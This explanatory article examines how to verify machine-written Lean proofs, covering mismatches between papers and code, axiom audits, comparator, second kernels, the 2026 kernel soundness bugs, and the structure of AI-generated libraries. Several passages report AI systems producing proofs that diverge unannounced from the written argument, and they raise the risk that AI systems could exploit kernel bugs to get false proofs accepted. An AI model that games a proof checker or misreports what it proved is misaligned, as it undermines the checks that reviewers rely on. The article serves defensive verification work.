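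A proof gives little protection against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. The classification of finite simple groups would be trivial to prove if a faulty definition of one family included every finite simple group, or if the definition of "simple" were so strict that no group satisfied it. A faulty definition of Ext could likewise have made the main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment trivial.

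A long proof is some evidence that no mistake in the formal statement has made it trivial to prove, because an AI system looking for any proof that Lean will accept would probably find a one-line proof if there were one. Length is weaker evidence against a subtle mistake, which might remove one difficult case and leave the rest of the theorem intact.

A better safeguard is to test the definitions, as Commelin and Topaz did. For example, the smallest sporadic group is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If somebody proves in Lean that the group in the library is simple and has 7,920 elements, nobody needs to read its definition closely. A reader could then check 26 short theorems, one for each sporadic group, instead of much of the code that defines the groups. This should work for any object that mathematicians already know well, though it isn't possible for every definition.

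The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has no proof, so it lacks even the evidence that Axiom's proof provides. Until someone proves facts of this kind about its definitions, a reader can check the statement only by reading its 10,000 lines.

### When the code proves a different theorem

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's theorem, as with about 38 of OpenAI's October results. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed they matched, since it described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers. His impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

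Buzzard's example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The conjecture compares two rings by their multiplicities, numbers that measure how badly behaved a space is at a point. The claimed proof places no restriction on the dimension or on two other properties of the rings. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in its own right.

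Someone who saw only that the paper came with a compiled Lean file could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of Lech's conjecture. The first and last of the four steps are enough to avoid this error, since they show that the two statements differ.

### The Navier–Stokes text and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down ("blow up"). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can blow up. Quanta Magazine reported that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it.

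OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, describes two main statements. In both, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One covers all of space, where it rules out solutions with bounded kinetic energy, and the other covers a fluid that repeats periodically. They correspond to two of the four alternatives in the Clay Institute's description of the problem.

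A theorem can match the official wording of a problem without answering the question people had in mind. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. A reader can see from the formal statement that the theorem allows an external force. Specialists have to judge whether a theorem about forced fluids is interesting enough, because comparing the code with the paper can't settle that.

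Bastounis and colleagues examined the individual steps of the proof and found that some intermediate results differ between the written paper and the Lean code, both in what they state and in how they are proved.

In one example, an operator *N* takes the derivative of a function *F* in a fixed direction. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F* using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5.

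Both versions write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each frequency *k* in two dimensions, and have to show that a certain total is finite. The paper's argument runs as follows:

- If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*| to the power *m* + 4 when the frequency grows.
- Taking *m* derivatives multiplies each wave by up to *m* powers of |*k*|, and inverting *N* costs at most one more.
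- What remains shrinks like 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions the total is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so this is enough.

The Lean proof calls a more general lemma about the sizes of the waves, which always uses four more derivatives than the order it is given. The proof passes it *m* + 1, where the extra 1 accounts for inverting *N*, so the total is *m* + 5. Programmers do the same when they call a library function that does slightly more work than they need. The paper's argument for this step is sound, so its lemma is correct and stronger than the Lean version.

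The other example comes from a part of the proof showing that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also involves how fast that difference changes from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them and a standard inequality, which introduces the extra term. The AI may have chosen this approach because formal proofs can't simply cite the literature. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, since neither obviously implies the other.

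They suggest that such differences arise because the AI, given a correct formal statement and a written proof, revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the code proves the statement, but the code's faithfulness to the written proof goes unchecked. In a small experiment, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows. They asked for this argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the true factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so a reader could wrongly take the compiled file as confirmation of the original argument.

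### What the mismatch puts in doubt

None of this is a reason to doubt OpenAI's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. If it is, and it differs from the Lean proof, the theorem has two proofs.

The mismatch does cast doubt on the idea that Lean has checked the paper. OpenAI describes its repository as containing "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers on fluid flow. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes Lemma 8.6. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

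How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who cites the blow-up theorem needs only the headline statement and its definitions. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 as printed is relying on text that Lean hasn't checked, and should either verify the argument or use the weaker Lean version. A student learning the method from the paper is also relying on unchecked text, which may contain errors that the code doesn't.

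A paper could reduce the problem by matching each numbered lemma with a Lean theorem and comparing the two statements. Anyone could then see a difference such as *m* + 4 against *m* + 5. If all the statements matched, the lemmas would be as reliable as the main theorem, and only the short arguments between them would be unchecked.

AI systems can help compare the formal statement with the original claim. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which lemma and which bound worried them, it located each discrepancy in the text and the code in a little over three minutes. This didn't test whether it could find mismatches without being told where to look, and checking its answers by hand took a great deal of time.

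### Can a machine check faithfulness?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem which, in their informal summary, means that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Whether the theorem rules out automatic translation depends on exactly what they assume and prove.

The theorem generalises the textbook example with *x* + *y* = *n*. It uses a list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in *n* and at least nine other unknowns. For each polynomial, an imaginary textbook defines a number as the least *n* for which no natural-number values of the other unknowns make the polynomial zero, then states a trivial identity about that number. A perfect translator must always respond, translating the passage correctly if the number exists and refusing if it doesn't.

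The proof uses the result that, for any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. So there is a least *n* for which the equation has no solution exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether such an input exists, even with the help of an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program stops on a given input.

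They then make the definitions more complicated by alternating "for every" and "there exists" conditions. Each further alternation gives a harder problem, and the sequence has no end. Their informal summary means that a translator that handled all such definitions would have to solve problems harder than those at any level of this sequence.

The theorem is correct, but it matters little for checking one paper. It rules out a translator that never fails on any text. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, yet programmers regularly verify particular programs. A recipient has one statement to check and can usually ask its author what it means.

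The difficulty in the example also comes more from the textbook than from the translation. An author who refers to "the least *n*" with some property ought to prove that there is one. A translator can make this requirement explicit with Lean's `Nat.find`, which returns the least number with a property only if the caller supplies a proof that such a number exists. The translation would then leave that proof as a visible gap for the author to fill. It wouldn't give a final answer in every case, as the theorem requires, but it would give the reader an accurate statement.

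The same paper recounts a case that is better evidence for caution. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Another looked at the material on algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib.

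Meta's project checked for faithfulness, but other AI models did most of the checking. They missed these errors, which Lean users found by reading the statements. Models have improved a great deal since the spring, so similar projects may now do better. Still, anyone who relies on an AI model to check a statement should at least have a person review a sample of its checks.

### Specifications as fallible software

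In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote a well-known attack on the idea that programmers could prove their programs correct. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) extend that attack to machine-written mathematics. They contend that a formal statement complex enough to capture an open problem is itself a large and delicate piece of software, and can contain hidden assumptions and mistakes like any other. If an AI system gets a definition slightly wrong, it can produce a valid proof of a theorem other than the one intended.

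DeMillo and Lipton's historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But *V* − *E* + *F* is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Euler had assumed that a solid had no holes or cavities, but mathematicians then lacked the concepts to say so precisely. According to DeMillo and Lipton, finding a suitable definition took another hundred years of counterexamples and argument.

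A proof can't show that its own specification is correct. The classification of finite simple groups needs a large specification, and an AI wrote both the formal definitions and the formal proof. If an AI misunderstands a concept, it could make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still compile.

This problem existed before formalization, and formalization makes it easier to find. Euler made his mistake on paper, where "solid" could mean one thing in the theorem and another in the proof. In Lean, an author has to define the word before stating the theorem. If the definition includes picture frames, Euler's formula is false and no proof of it will compile. If the definition excludes them, readers can see that the theorem doesn't cover them.

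Formal work can also improve definitions. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a group, whose usual definition requires every element to have an inverse. Lean's definition requires only a left inverse, because one can prove that it is also a right inverse. The refinement is small, but it comes from the kind of scrutiny that DeMillo and Lipton fear will disappear.

Some of their other claims are too strong. They predict that formal provers will never succeed on truly interesting theorems because the definitions constantly change, but Lean has already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the blow-up of Navier–Stokes solutions. They also write that mathematicians must spend days questioning the definitions in OpenAI's October release before they can assess its proofs. That may be true for some papers, but not for the nine lines about the zeta function.

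The objection is therefore strongest when a statement depends on many new definitions and the same AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof. Programmers deal with a similar risk by agreeing on a specification before anyone writes the code. Formal Conjectures makes this possible in mathematics, because people can examine and correct the statement of a conjecture before anyone has a proof to defend. An AI system that later attempts the conjecture has to prove that version and can't change the definitions to make its task easier.

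## Checking that the proof compiles and can be trusted

Once the formal statement is right, a recipient can check the proof without reading it. Buzzard's November post on Xena lists four questions to ask about a Lean repository. The first is about the statement, and the other three are whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the expected axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The tool comparator, which checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement, helps answer the last three.

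| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build the code in isolation | Steps that Lean rejects, missing files | A leftover `sorry`, an extra axiom |
| List the axioms | A `sorry` or extra axiom anywhere in the proof or its lemmas | Code that tampers with Lean's own report |
| Run comparator | A proof of a different statement, a forbidden axiom | A mistake in the trusted statement, some kernel bugs |
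| Re-check with an independent kernel | A false proof that relies on a bug in the official kernel | A proof that gets past both kernels, a flaw in the logic they share |

### Building the code

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Buzzard notes that such a program could, in theory, delete all of a user's files, so he compiles AI-generated projects in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer.

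Checking that a proof compiles eliminates many bad proofs. In December 2025 Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that proofs by cranks and AI systems often didn't compile. But a successful build is weak evidence by itself, since a proof containing `sorry` still compiles in Lean with only a warning.

Lean can also display a proof as checked when it has not passed the check. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in one of Lean's text-handling functions while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean 4.33.1 marks a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Faults like this are a good reason to repeat the final check in a separate program that contains as little of the rest of Lean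 as possible.

### Missing proofs and extra axioms

The command `#print axioms` gives an answer like this:

```
'infinitely_many_primes' depends on axioms:
  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's names for its three standard axioms. A leftover `sorry` would appear in the list as `sorryAx`.

An unfamiliar axiom in the list isn't always a sign of cheating. Rute could imagine a good proof that assumes one important earlier result because it is too hard to verify in Lean. The proof then depends on that result being true. Rute warned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

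The list of axioms can also change when the file hasn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for it, and Lean 4.36.0 adds the axiom of choice because it finds a different proof of a small supporting fact, one that uses choice. The theorem still means the same thing. Most mathematicians accept choice and can ignore the change, but anyone who advertises a proof as free of choice has to check the list again after each update.

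The website Artificial Wasteland, which describes some of its results as checked in Lean, applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 files behind those claims. Six kernels accepted every file. Under the newest Lean, two files no longer compiled and eight theorems relied on more axioms than the site had stated. The most frequent problem was in the site's English text, where thirteen statements claimed more than the files proved.

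A dishonest author can defeat `#print axioms`, because the command runs inside the same program as the code it inspects. DeMillo and Lipton mention attacks that got false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. A recipient who doesn't trust the author needs a check that the author's code can't tamper with.

### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Comparator provides such a check. The recipient, or someone the recipient trusts, writes a short challenge file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof:

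```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ N < p := by
  sorry
```

Whoever writes the proof supplies a solution of any length. Comparator then checks that the solution proves exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms. It runs the kernel in a separate process so that the solution's code can't interfere with the result. If an AI system redefined "prime" to make the theorem easier, the solution's statement would not match the required one, and Comparator would reject it.

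Somebody still has to check that the challenge file states the intended result. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, gives part of this job to a language model. Tao explains in *Palomar* (2026) that each entry has a challenge file, a solution and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the solution against the challenge file, and the model judges whether the challenge file appears to match the description. Comparator's check is mechanical, but the model's verdict can vary between runs. Tao, who is on the registry's scientific advisory board, stresses that the two checks together fall well short of human peer review, which also considers whether a result is new and interesting.

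### Re-checking with another kernel

Comparator still depends on a kernel, and kernels, like other programs, have bugs. Lean produces a complete proof term for every theorem, so other programs can check the same term. The best-known alternative to the official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. If the official kernel wrongly accepts a proof, nanoda will probably reject it, unless it also has a bug that lets the proof through.

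Leonardo de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes how Lean, which de Moura created, made this easier in October. The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and re-checks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if it detects corrupted memory instead of risking a wrong answer.

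These tools work well for Mathlib, which one of the new kernels can check in about 100 seconds, but they don't yet work for the largest machine-written projects. De Moura gives as examples Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a repository of more than 50 million lines for the Courtade–Kumar theorem, and reports that people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. The developers want more compact export files and a way to re-check only the parts that have changed.

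### Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard was partway through a five-year, £1 million project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic asked him to look at its code. An internal model had written more than 13.4 million lines in 11 days. He tried to compile the code in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

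The code compiled there, and comparator accepted it. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's post about the result, reports that compilation took nearly 20 times as long as it does for Mathlib. The code has five to six times as many lines as Mathlib, so the average line took more than three times as long to compile. Anyone may repeat the test, but few mathematicians have a suitable machine, so for now most have to trust someone else's report of the outcome.

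The proof follows a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Taylor. This part of the code works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Other people had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, so together the two results cover every odd prime exponent. Combining them requires only their statements.

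Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem itself from the formalization. He was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was correct, most number theorists were completely sure, and as far as he can tell the code adds no new ideas. It also doesn't finish his own project, because he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that would let people explore the modern proof.

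Buzzard learned more about autoformalization. If AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature in 11 days, it can soon do the same for new research. He expects this to expose papers that rely on results that are "known to the experts" but have no written proof. He is especially curious about the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, because he has doubts about the state of its literature.

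Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case in one respect, because decades of scrutiny had already convinced people that the proof was correct. If nobody has read a machine-written proof of a new theorem, nearly all confidence in it has to come from the checks. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people first ran it through an independent checker.

### A false proof that two kernels accepted

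DeMillo and Lipton object that such checks only postpone the problem, because somebody has to check the checker. A person who trusts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system that runs both. DeMillo and Lipton cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that inspecting a program's source code isn't enough to establish that the program is trustworthy, since the tools that compile it could be compromised.

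This objection gained some force in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture, which is about a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

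The proof was invalid. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel omitted a check when it processed a complicated kind of data type. This is called a soundness bug because it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July, and the Lean team pushed a fix within an hour. Ordinary Lean code couldn't have triggered the bug, since an earlier stage of Lean rejects the faulty input. De Moura classes the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic.

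Nanoda did perform the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both flaws. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug came to light, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but the two kernels had different bugs. Their explanation fits a third kernel, lean4lean, much better, because it had the same bug as the official kernel after its author copied that part of the design. A second kernel therefore offers much less protection if it is a translation of the first.

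The bug behind the false proof also worked against comparator, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), which advise anyone dealing with possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well. Earlier that month, comparator had been enough to protect against another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), malicious code could use that bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, and comparator runs them in separate processes.

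Kumar's proof was a demonstration and couldn't have misled anyone for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he used it to publicise a company whose product relies on a rival checker, and that anyone who reviewed the file could find the cheat, as could Anthropic's model Claude. The post's author has bet that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.

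### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts Lean with systems whose kernels contain only a few basic principles. Their developers derive complicated data types and recursive functions from those principles outside the kernel, where a programming mistake can't produce a false theorem. Paulson compares this laborious work to breaking rocks. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the even more minimal HOL Light and HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness.

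Paulson is also sceptical about second kernels. He knew of no independent checker that had caught a false proof accepted by the main kernel, and likened using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this argument. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs show that independent programmers often avoid each other's mistakes. But they came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no second kernel had ever caught a false proof in normal use.

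Lean's developers are now simplifying the official kernel, which is partly what Paulson wants. In October they also released con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organisation that maintains Lean. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which they are all true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one if the program runs as written.

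Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this was the checker people used for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some assumptions remain:

- **The compiler.** A fault in Lean's compiler could make con-leche behave differently from its source code. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version goes through a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same fault.
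- **The official kernel.** It checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the argument is partly circular. A kernel bug would matter here only if that particular proof happened to depend on it.
- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is itself consistent.

Mathematicians already make much the same assumption about set theory in their ordinary work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms stating that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. So trusting Lean's logic means assuming slightly more than standard set theory, but nothing unusual in the subject.

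DeMillo and Lipton are right that this chain of trust never ends in certainty. But they make it look longer than it is by including the language model that wrote the proof. Readers don't have to trust the model, because the kernel would reject a faulty proof from any source. DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of manuscripts in October as evidence that the automated pipeline is unreliable, but the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so they are not evidence against the kernel.

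### How the remaining risk compares with refereeing

Referees are fallible too, and they usually fail in more ordinary ways. A tired expert can miss a sign error or accept a plausible but false step. Honest authors often make such mistakes, and a kernel routinely catches them. Triggering the Lean kernel bugs of 2026, by contrast, required code that an honest author would have little reason to write.

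An AI system under pressure to produce an accepted proof might have a reason to exploit a bug in Lean. Breitner calls this worry theoretical so far because he has never seen an AI agent try it unless someone asked it to. But his experience covers only a short period, and AI models are getting better at finding bugs. A recipient should therefore treat machine-written code as potentially hostile and check it with current versions of at least two kernels with separate origins.

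Formal checking also covers more of the argument. A referee usually accepts the theorems that a paper cites, whereas Lean requires a proof of everything down to the axioms. But referees can notice problems that a kernel does not check for, such as a definition that fails to capture the intended concept. They can also be excellent at finding gaps. Refereeing in 1993 exposed a serious gap in Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he and Taylor took about a year to repair.

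Formal libraries and published mathematics also recover from errors differently. DeMillo and Lipton fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma enters a shared library and corrupts everything built on it. This could happen, since a single contradiction is enough to prove any statement. But once somebody has fixed the kernel, a computer can re-check the whole library and list the proofs that no longer pass. When a published theorem turns out to be false, people have to check which of the papers citing it relied on the mistake.

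If a proof passes all four checks, a reader can reasonably believe that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and can be more confident of this than of a long proof that has only been refereed. The checks don't justify trusting the accompanying paper or considering the result important. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because of a Lean certificate is "basically an appeal to authority". He believes such theorems, but doesn't claim to know that they are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself.

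The same applies to most of the theorems mathematicians cite from one another's papers. A Lean certificate is an unusually good authority because a sceptic can rerun the checks, but somebody has to have run them first. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's October release, although he had no reason to think any of the proofs would fail.

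## Judging how a machine-written proof is organised

A proof can pass all of these checks and still be of little use to anyone who wants to build on it. Mathlib's maintainers have a slogan for this in Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*: "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point". They promise to maintain indefinitely any code they accept, so they look for code that later changes are unlikely to break. They also want general definitions, and theorems that assume as little and conclude as much as possible. Dropping an unnecessary assumption helps even people who could prove it, because they no longer have to prove it every time they use the theorem.

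In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization, but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. An expert can review a few thousand lines of code in a week, but not a few million. Researchers have therefore tried two methods that need less expert time, counting features of the code and asking language models to review it.

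### Inline claims and proof length

Many of the counts concern the tactic `have`, which states an intermediate fact, proves it and names it inside the current proof. Euclid's proof in Lean might contain three of these inline claims:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ N < p := by
  have h1 : 1 < N.factorial + 1 :=
    Nat.succ_lt_succ (Nat.factorial_pos N)
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdiv⟩ :=
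    exists_prime_factor (N.factorial + 1) h1
  refine ⟨p, hp, ?_⟩
  by_contra hle
  have h2 : p ∣ N.factorial :=
    Nat.dvd_factorial hp.pos (by omega)
  have h3 : p ∣ 1 := (Nat.dvd_add_right h2).mp hdiv
  exact hp.one_lt.ne' (Nat.dvd_one.mp h3)
```

The line with `obtain` doesn't count as a claim, because it only unpacks what the lemma already provides. Nobody else is likely to need the three claims, so they belong where they are. But if a proof contains forty such claims, some would probably be useful to other proofs as separate lemmas.

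For *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino counted inline claims and several other features in six libraries and compared each library with Mathlib. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI drafted some of it. Besides Mathlib, this group includes CSLib, for computer science, and PhysLib, for physics. The other four libraries are AI-generated, with little or no line-by-line human review:

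- Tau Ceti, with 6.5 million lines.
- FormalFrontier, a collection of 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers.
- CSLib Frontier, which builds on CSLib.
- Atlas, Meta's library of textbook mathematics.

The table gives the range within each group. It includes figures for Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs where Asher and Pellegrino report them. A token is a single word, number or symbol in the code.

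| Measure | Human-written | AI-generated | Mathlib's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with an inline claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Median proof length in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 | – |
| Declarations that are instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | 6.4% |
| Declarations marked private | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |
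| Text in declarations used exactly once | 31–43% | 37–61% | – |

The high averages come from many proofs rather than a few extreme ones. In Atlas, the library with the most inline claims, nearly one theorem in five has five or more, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. Proof length alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the AI-generated proofs introduce 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written libraries.

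Inline claims are hard to reuse and can also be a nuisance to readers. *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-generated proofs, criticises "walls of have", which fill the list of available facts for little gain. It favours tactics such as `refine` and `apply`, which work backwards from the goal and replace it with simpler goals.

### Instances, private lemmas and explicit arguments

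Mathlib contains thousands of theorems about general structures such as groups. Suppose someone writing a new library defines an object and proves that it is a group. If they register this fact as an instance, Lean can apply the theorems about groups to the new object automatically. Otherwise, users have to supply the fact by hand whenever they need it. The low rate of instances in the AI-generated libraries suggests that users can apply fewer general results to the new objects without extra work.

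Users can't cite a private lemma from another file, which is worse than the inconvenience of explicit arguments. The first argument of `exists_prime_factor`, the number *n*, needn't be explicit, because Lean could infer it from the second. If the author had made *n* implicit by putting it in curly brackets, Euclid's proof could call the lemma with `h1` alone. Some arguments have to be explicit because Lean can't infer them, so this count shows only that a library's theorems are probably more awkward to use than they need to be.

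The last row of the table measures reuse within a library, as the share of code in declarations that exactly one other declaration uses. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, this code makes up more than half of the library, much of it in chains of lemmas that are each used only by the next. Such chains split a long argument into steps that other proofs don't share. However, this measure separates the two groups poorly, since FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti, at 37% and 42%, both fall below PhysLib's 43%.

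Unused declarations are not necessarily a fault either. Mathlib has the largest share of them because, as a reference library, it provides results for people outside it.

Asher and Pellegrino found little sign of copied code in the four AI-generated libraries. At most 2% of the proof text in any of them was repeated, compared with 8% in CSLib and 6% in PhysLib. Repetition tends to fall as libraries grow, which favours the larger AI-generated ones, and the count misses facts proved twice in different words.

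### How much purpose, subject and age explain

The proofs in Mathlib's archive, which people wrote and reviewed, have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, more than four times the rate in the main library. Someone proving only one result has little reason to turn each step into a lemma for others to use. A high rate of inline claims may therefore show that the author, human or AI, was trying to prove a single result.

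A library's purpose doesn't explain every difference. The archive resembles the rest of Mathlib in its use of instances, private declarations and explicit arguments. Tau Ceti's developers intend it for reuse, but it has the same rate of inline claims as the archive. In every library, theorems that other declarations use have more inline claims on average than theorems that nothing else uses (3.47 against 2.17 in Atlas), which is the opposite of what we would expect if the extra claims came from one-off target theorems.

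The number of inline claims per theorem also depends on the subject, ranging from 0.03 to 0.52 across Mathlib's own areas. CSLib and CSLib Frontier make a better comparison because they cover the same subject, though they differ in size and aim. CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and 4.1% of its declarations are private, while the figures for CSLib Frontier are 1.61 and 18.7%. Comparing Mathlib with the AI-generated libraries is further complicated by its years of refactoring, which none of them has had.

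Asher and Pellegrino also tried several dozen statistics and reported the ones that best illustrated the differences, so a typical statistic would separate the groups less clearly. They don't claim to have estimated the effect of AI authorship, because they had so few libraries.

More basically, nobody has shown that these numbers reflect what maintainers mean by quality. Asher and Pellegrino suggest a test but have not yet run it. Large projects often revise material before moving it into Mathlib. If the numbers reflect quality, the revised code should score closer to Mathlib than the original did. Until somebody runs this test, the numbers are best used to decide which files to read.

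### Do the inline claims do any work?

Counting inline claims does not distinguish useful claims from pointless ones. *Quality, Elegance, Discipline* examines how such claims look in the source file. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) instead examined proof terms, the programs that Lean's kernel checks, and asked whether each claim shortens its proof.

One can remove an inline claim by copying its proof into every place that uses it. Logicians call the use of such a claim a cut, and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts can always be eliminated in standard systems of logic. Eliminating them can make a proof much longer. The philosopher George Boolos gave an example that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

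Ordinary claims save much less. If a proof uses a claim *u* times and the claim's own proof has size *s*, naming the claim saves space only when (*u* − 1) × *s* is greater than *u* + 1. For a claim used twice, this means its proof must have a size of at least 4. Naming a claim that is used only once makes the whole proof longer, because the naming takes space and avoids no copying. All three claims in Euclid's proof above are used only once.

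Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's October release and compared them with Mathlib and two human research projects, one on a theorem of Lennart Carleson and one on turning a sphere inside out. Aryal included the human projects because, like OpenAI's, they were written to prove particular results.

| Measure | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per 100 steps, median project | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
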